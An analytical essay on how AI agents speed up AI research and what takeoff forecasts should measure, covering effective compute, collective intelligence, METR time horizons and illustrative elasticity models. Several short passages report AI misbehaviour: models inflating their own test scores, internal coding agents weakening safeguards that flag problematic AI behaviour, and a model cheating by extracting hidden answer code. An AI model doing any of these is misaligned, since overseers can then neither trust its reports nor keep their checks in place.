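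Even mathematicians still have to check AI results. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, and revised fourteen others.

Parts of AI research resemble mathematics in this respect. An AI system's speed is easy to measure, and Kirgis and colleagues note that companies have used agents productively to make their systems more efficient, though they don't expect such work alone to produce explosive progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider an intermediate possibility, in which AI rapidly improves at the narrow skills needed to find better algorithms without becoming much better at most other valuable work.

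But a task can be easy to measure and still be hard for agents. Serving code is meant to run models quickly and cheaply, and a company can measure speed and cost, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of that work. This may be because the code also has to fit into a large existing system without breaking anything, which is harder to test.

### What still comes from outside

People still choose most of the research questions, though this may soon change. When OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they criticised the agents' judgement. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These recollections cover only a handful of ideas, so they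 are weak evidence of a trend, though the researchers are the people best placed to notice one.

AI already does some of the checking, largely because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity for closer examination each week, and IT之家 reports that only about 50 of them go to a person. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, not mistaken results, but AI may also take over checking research results if agents produce them faster than people can review them.

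Letting AI check research removes a bottleneck only if it checks well. One reason to doubt that it will is that the models in Epoch AI's test knowingly inflated their own scores. Another is that, according to EconoTimes, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If false results get through, later research will build on them, which may waste several times as much time as was saved on checking.

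Computing power is the input that AI can do least to supply by thinking. Genewein and colleagues combine the amount of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms into a single measure, effective compute, which has recently grown about 11-fold a year. Each year, better hardware multiplied it by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up, algorithms account for 45% of the growth, or 58% if their factor is 6, as one estimate suggests. So an AI that took over all algorithm research without speeding it up would supply about half of this growth. The rest would still come from chip factories, power stations and investors. Faster research could make up for slower growth in hardware, but only if experiments didn't slow the research down.

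The amount of work that needs people is shrinking quickly. If a researcher again has to do every task that agents fail to finish, this time with tasks of two to four hours, agents could have made the work at most 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.85 times as fast in October. If the odds of success keep rising at the same rate, agents will complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and could make the work at most 3.4 times as fast. This projection rests on only two data points, and the choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. Better tests may not resolve this uncertainty soon, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

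The trend is less informative about the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. A researcher may take a few minutes to decide whether to abandon a line of research after a disappointing first result, and would seldom give that decision to an agent as a separate task.

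## What takeoff models should measure if intelligence is collective

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI progress speeds up once AI contributes to AI research. People who build these models usually track the ability of a single AI model, because benchmarks are cheap to run and every new release gets a score. But if much of the ability that produces better AI belongs to groups, a forecast could be badly wrong even if every score in it is accurate.

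### The collective view

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect an explosion, but not the kind Good described. They call the idea of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what others had learned without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues regard the accounting system as functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

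AI agents could form new social units much faster than people did. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work and combine the results, and a copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. They think large populations of agents will need well-defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury, which allow a court to work regardless of who fills them.

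Digital minds might also avoid some of the coordination problems that slow human organisations down. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive more or less could, and that copies of one model can directly share what they learn. Digital minds might therefore be easier to coordinate than people, although Chollet expected smarter parts to be harder to coordinate.

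History is less one-sided than Evans and colleagues suggest. Their primate example rests on the hypothesis that life in larger groups favoured brains that could cope with it, which would mean that individual brains improved along with the groups. Writing supports their case better, because it transformed what societies could do while brains stayed the same. But human brains evolve so slowly that culture and organisation had to supply nearly all the progress of recorded history. Engineers can change an AI's design quickly, and Genewein and colleagues think improvements to the individual could therefore play a much larger part for AI than they did for people. New social units have produced leaps in intelligence before, but this doesn't show that the next leap must come from them.

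Evans and colleagues also don't estimate speed. They count language and writing as intelligence explosions, although both took thousands of years to transform human life, and they say that in a real sense the present explosion has already begun. Their account is consistent with AI far exceeding human ability in two years or in fifty.

### Debates inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also helped produce the main experimental evidence for the collective view. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to several ordinary models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Another AI model then read the chains of thought and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering questions, changing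 perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them.

After adjusting for length, Kim, Lai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of perspective 21 points more often. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection that the molecule was not benzene. The ordinary model never corrected itself and got the answer wrong.

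Counting such behaviour cannot show that it improves the answers, so the researchers also changed it directly. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then had the model play Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

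In a third experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a small model on the game and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model began to question itself and set approaches against each other without being rewarded for either. Models learned faster if they had first studied written dialogues rather than monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, the models that had studied dialogues reached 38% accuracy, and those that had studied monologues reached 28%.

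These results are good evidence that something about conversational reasoning helps, but weaker evidence that the benefit is social. The researchers picked the surprise pattern from many candidates, and strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, which it can do without simulating a second speaker. The model that wasn't trained on dialogues eventually caught up with the one that was, though by then it had developed conversational habits of its own.

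Even if internal debate causes the gain, it is not obvious which view the finding supports. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. A forecaster can leave that question open, because the gain appears in the model's own score either way. A laboratory that adds such a model to an existing team has raised component ability c, which is all the no-ceiling view requires. The study even suggests that one model can acquire some of the advantages of a group.

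The collective view holds only if separate agents add something that a single model cannot supply. On the *Palau*, the bearing-takers stood on opposite sides of the ship and saw different landmarks, and neither could have learned what the other saw by debating with himself. The voices in one chain of thought share the same training and evidence, and probably many of the same mistakes, as the copies of one model did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests. The study therefore supports what Evans and colleagues believe about how good reasoning works, but not their forecast of where growth will come from.

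### Superintelligence measured against organisations

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with an organisation, whereas Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with "any man". Under their definition, an AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do so in virtually every field, and perhaps ten times as fast.

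The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Otherwise, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and the comparison would break down. In the notation P = F(c, n, I, E), the definition compares the performance P of two whole systems and fixes the human system's surroundings, E. This closes the gap in Good's argument between outperforming each researcher in a laboratory and outperforming the laboratory as a whole.

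The definition also makes it much less important whether a "single" AI could undergo an intelligence explosion, since one superintelligence may consist of millions of running copies. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence: more computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; groups of agents; and recursive self-improvement. The collective view corresponds only to the third, and progress on each route could help the others.

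They consider groups of agents especially hard to forecast because scientists understand little about how new abilities emerge from many interacting parts. Today's AI teams often gain from working in parallel, but their specialisation is often superficial, for instance when copies of the same model receive different instructions. It is still unclear whether a group of near-identical models can gain much from a real division of labour.

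If intelligence is collective, a group of AI agents might improve itself without a better model. Specialisation saves resources, the group uses them to add members, and a larger group can support narrower specialists. Suppose each round of specialisation lets the same resources support 10% more agents. After ten rounds the group is 2.6 times as large, although the model's benchmark score has not changed. Genewein and colleagues call this cooperative self-improvement and think it is unclear whether it will play a major or minor role.

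They also considered a different definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it performs about equally well with and without help from a large group of people. They rejected it, partly because it could be much harder to meet. It might be the more useful test for takeoff models, because it would show when the system no longer needed people. It is also easier to carry out, since a laboratory can compare its agents' work with and without human help, but nobody can hire 20,000 experts for ten years and limit them to the technology of 2010.

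### Four candidate units

Forecasters can choose among units of very different size.

| Unit | Possible measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Benchmark index or time horizon | Component ability | How many agents are at work, how they cooperate, and what holds them up |
| A team at fixed cost | Progress per dollar on a set task | Ability, numbers and organisation together | Growth in the budget, and work unlike the task |
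| A laboratory | Rate at which its algorithms improve | Experiments, chips and human judgement as well | Which of these caused a change |
| The economy | GDP or company revenue | Investment that pays for more chips as well | Rapid change confined to AI research |

The best-known measure of a model is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

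METR's time-horizon measure leaves out most collective work by design. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could divide them up. Its tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, according to a note by one of the measure's creators (METR, 2026). According to the note, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. The measure cannot distinguish between the two because none of its tasks involves a multi-turn conversation with a person.

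A time horizon contains almost the same information as a benchmark index, although it sounds closer to real research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compared METR's horizons with a standard ability score, of the kind examiners calculate from which questions each candidate gets right. After rescaling, the ability score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithmic horizons. Switching from one to the other therefore changes little more than the scale, and the unit of analysis is still the model. According to the paper, there is also no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than those tested so far, which take people up to about 30 hours.

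Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under 2 hours to over 20. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which show a weakness that a single number can hide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. If choosing what to test is the slowest part of a laboratory's work, a longer horizon on programming tasks may do little to increase its output.

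Whole teams can be compared by how much progress they make on the same budget. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people make more progress than AI agents for the same money. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

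A budget can pay for one expensive agent or many cheap ones, so the measure can reflect how well the agents are organised as well as how good the model is. But the result changes with prices, and few research problems have a score as clear as training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR tested agents working alone, although researchers usually work with AI. METR sketched only a hypothetical curve for teams of people and AI, but its pilot study with the fine-tuning script measured teams of one person working with AI.

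A laboratory's output is closest to the quantity that drives self-improvement because it already reflects every bottleneck, but it is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate progress in algorithms as the part of AI improvement that extra computing power does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for AI training of threefold to tenfold a year. One study they cite found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, some discoveries by automated researchers might bring little benefit until the laboratory had enough chips to use them.

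Measuring output also does not show what caused it. If a laboratory's progress doubles, the reason may be better models, more agents, more chips, or an idea from a competitor. Companies do not publish most of the information that could distinguish between these explanations.

The economy includes one more loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips, but the economy reacts slowly to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. An acceleration in AI research could therefore be far advanced before it showed up in GDP, and weak links elsewhere in the economy would delay the effect on GDP further.

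### What current models track

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* already forecasts a collective quantity, "AI research effort", which is the number of human researchers needed to match the contribution of all the world's AI systems. It estimates that efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many equally able AIs each year, and that the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold a year. Together these make AI research effort grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Forethought expects even faster growth if developers use some of the gains to make the AIs smarter instead of running more of them.

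This covers the ability of each component (c) and the number of components (n), but not the structure of their interactions (I). Forethought assumes that research effort grows in line with the number of AIs, and acknowledges that others may disagree. Effort is also an input to research, so output may not grow in proportion to it. If 1% more agents raised research output by only 0.4%, 25 times as many agents would produce about 3.6 times the output.

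The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies much more on a measure of single models. It uses the growth of METR's time horizon to predict when AI will be able to automate coding. METR warns that the result is highly sensitive to how much harder or easier each further doubling of the horizon becomes. Changing this one parameter can move the predicted date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

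A simple example shows why the parameter has so much influence. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon doubles ten times in 40 months and becomes about 1,000 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in the same 40 months. The first few doublings look almost alike in both cases, so past scores are little help in telling which is right. Data on how laboratories' work changes as the horizon grows might help more than further scores.

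Epoch AI tracks several quantities separately, including its capabilities index for models, the world's supply of chips, and the staff and revenue of AI companies. Its researchers have also published a growth model that links AI ability to investment and the wider economy. Tracking the quantities separately makes it easier to notice when they diverge. For example, the two models that led Epoch AI's index were among those that Hong found inadequate at real work.

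Cunningham and colleagues combine the ability and number of AI agents in one formula:

AI labour = K × e^(γ × index score)

Here K is the computing power that runs the agents, and γ (gamma) measures how much the agents' ability matters relative to their number. They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point on Epoch AI's index is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more agents. The 16 points that Anthropic's models gained after February 2025 would then be equivalent to having 11 to 120 times as many agents.

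Numbers can grow just as dramatically. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. According to the formula, a 100-fold increase in K adds as much AI labour as 15 to 31 points on the index, but benchmark scores would not reflect it. The rise must have started from a very low level, and the estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Like Forethought, Cunningham and colleagues leave out how well the agents work together. But even if the formula is far off, a forecaster who looked only at scores would have missed a large change.

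### When the choice changes the forecast

The choice of unit does not always matter. Suppose a laboratory's research output P depends on the ability c of its AI agents and on their number n:

P = c^0.3 × n^0.4

All three quantities equal 1 today. The exponents are elasticities, invented for illustration. If ability rises fourfold and the number of agents stays the same, output rises to 4^0.3, or about 1.52. A forecaster who tracks the laboratory's output will make the same forecast as one who tracks model scores, provided the second knows the elasticity.

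If the laboratory also runs ten times as many agents, output grows by a further factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.51, and the two changes together multiply output by about 3.8. A forecast based on model scores would still be a 1.52-fold increase, which is only 31% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

A bottleneck can make the forecast from model scores too high instead of too low. Suppose that laboratory projects spend 70% of their time waiting for experiments, and that AI can speed up only the other 30%. If that part becomes 3.8 times as fast, whole projects become only 1.28 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make them only 1.43 times as fast, which is still less than the forecast.

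| What changes | Forecast from model scores | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Ability rises 4-fold | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Ability rises 4-fold and agents 10-fold | 1.52 | 3.8 |
| The same, but 70% of the time goes on experiments | 1.52 | 1.28 |

A model can fit past data well and still make these errors. Suppose that in every past period ability rose fourfold, the number of agents rose tenfold, and output rose 3.8-fold. A forecaster who looked only at ability would estimate the elasticity of output with respect to ability at 0.96, meaning output is almost proportional to ability. The forecasts would be accurate as long as ability and the number of agents kept growing together. If a chip shortage then fixed the number of agents, the next fourfold rise in ability would increase output by 52%, compared with a forecast of 280%.

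Organisation can change the outcome too. If the agents are copies that keep making the same mistakes, the elasticity of output with respect to their number might be 0.1, and ten agents would produce only 26% more than one. A laboratory that raised the elasticity to 0.4, perhaps by giving its agents different evidence and a reliable check on their answers, would double the output of the same ten agents. Evans and colleagues expect this kind of growth, and a takeoff model based only on scores cannot capture it.

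A takeoff model for AI research should forecast the laboratory's output and treat the AI model's ability, the number of agents and the supply of experiments as separate inputs. Forecasters still need scores for individual AI models to tell whether output grew because the models improved or because the laboratory ran more of them.

The most useful missing number may be the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. In their model, one more index point raises total research effort by γ times that share, if the laboratory divides its budget efficiently. Self-sustaining improvement needs a 15% increase per point, so agents would have to take up about half of the research budget if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

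A laboratory could also measure the elasticities directly. It could randomly assign some research groups a better model, some ten times as many agents, some both and some neither, while keeping each group's computing power for experiments the same. If the extra agents helped little, the laboratory could organise them differently and repeat the test before concluding that adding agents does not help.
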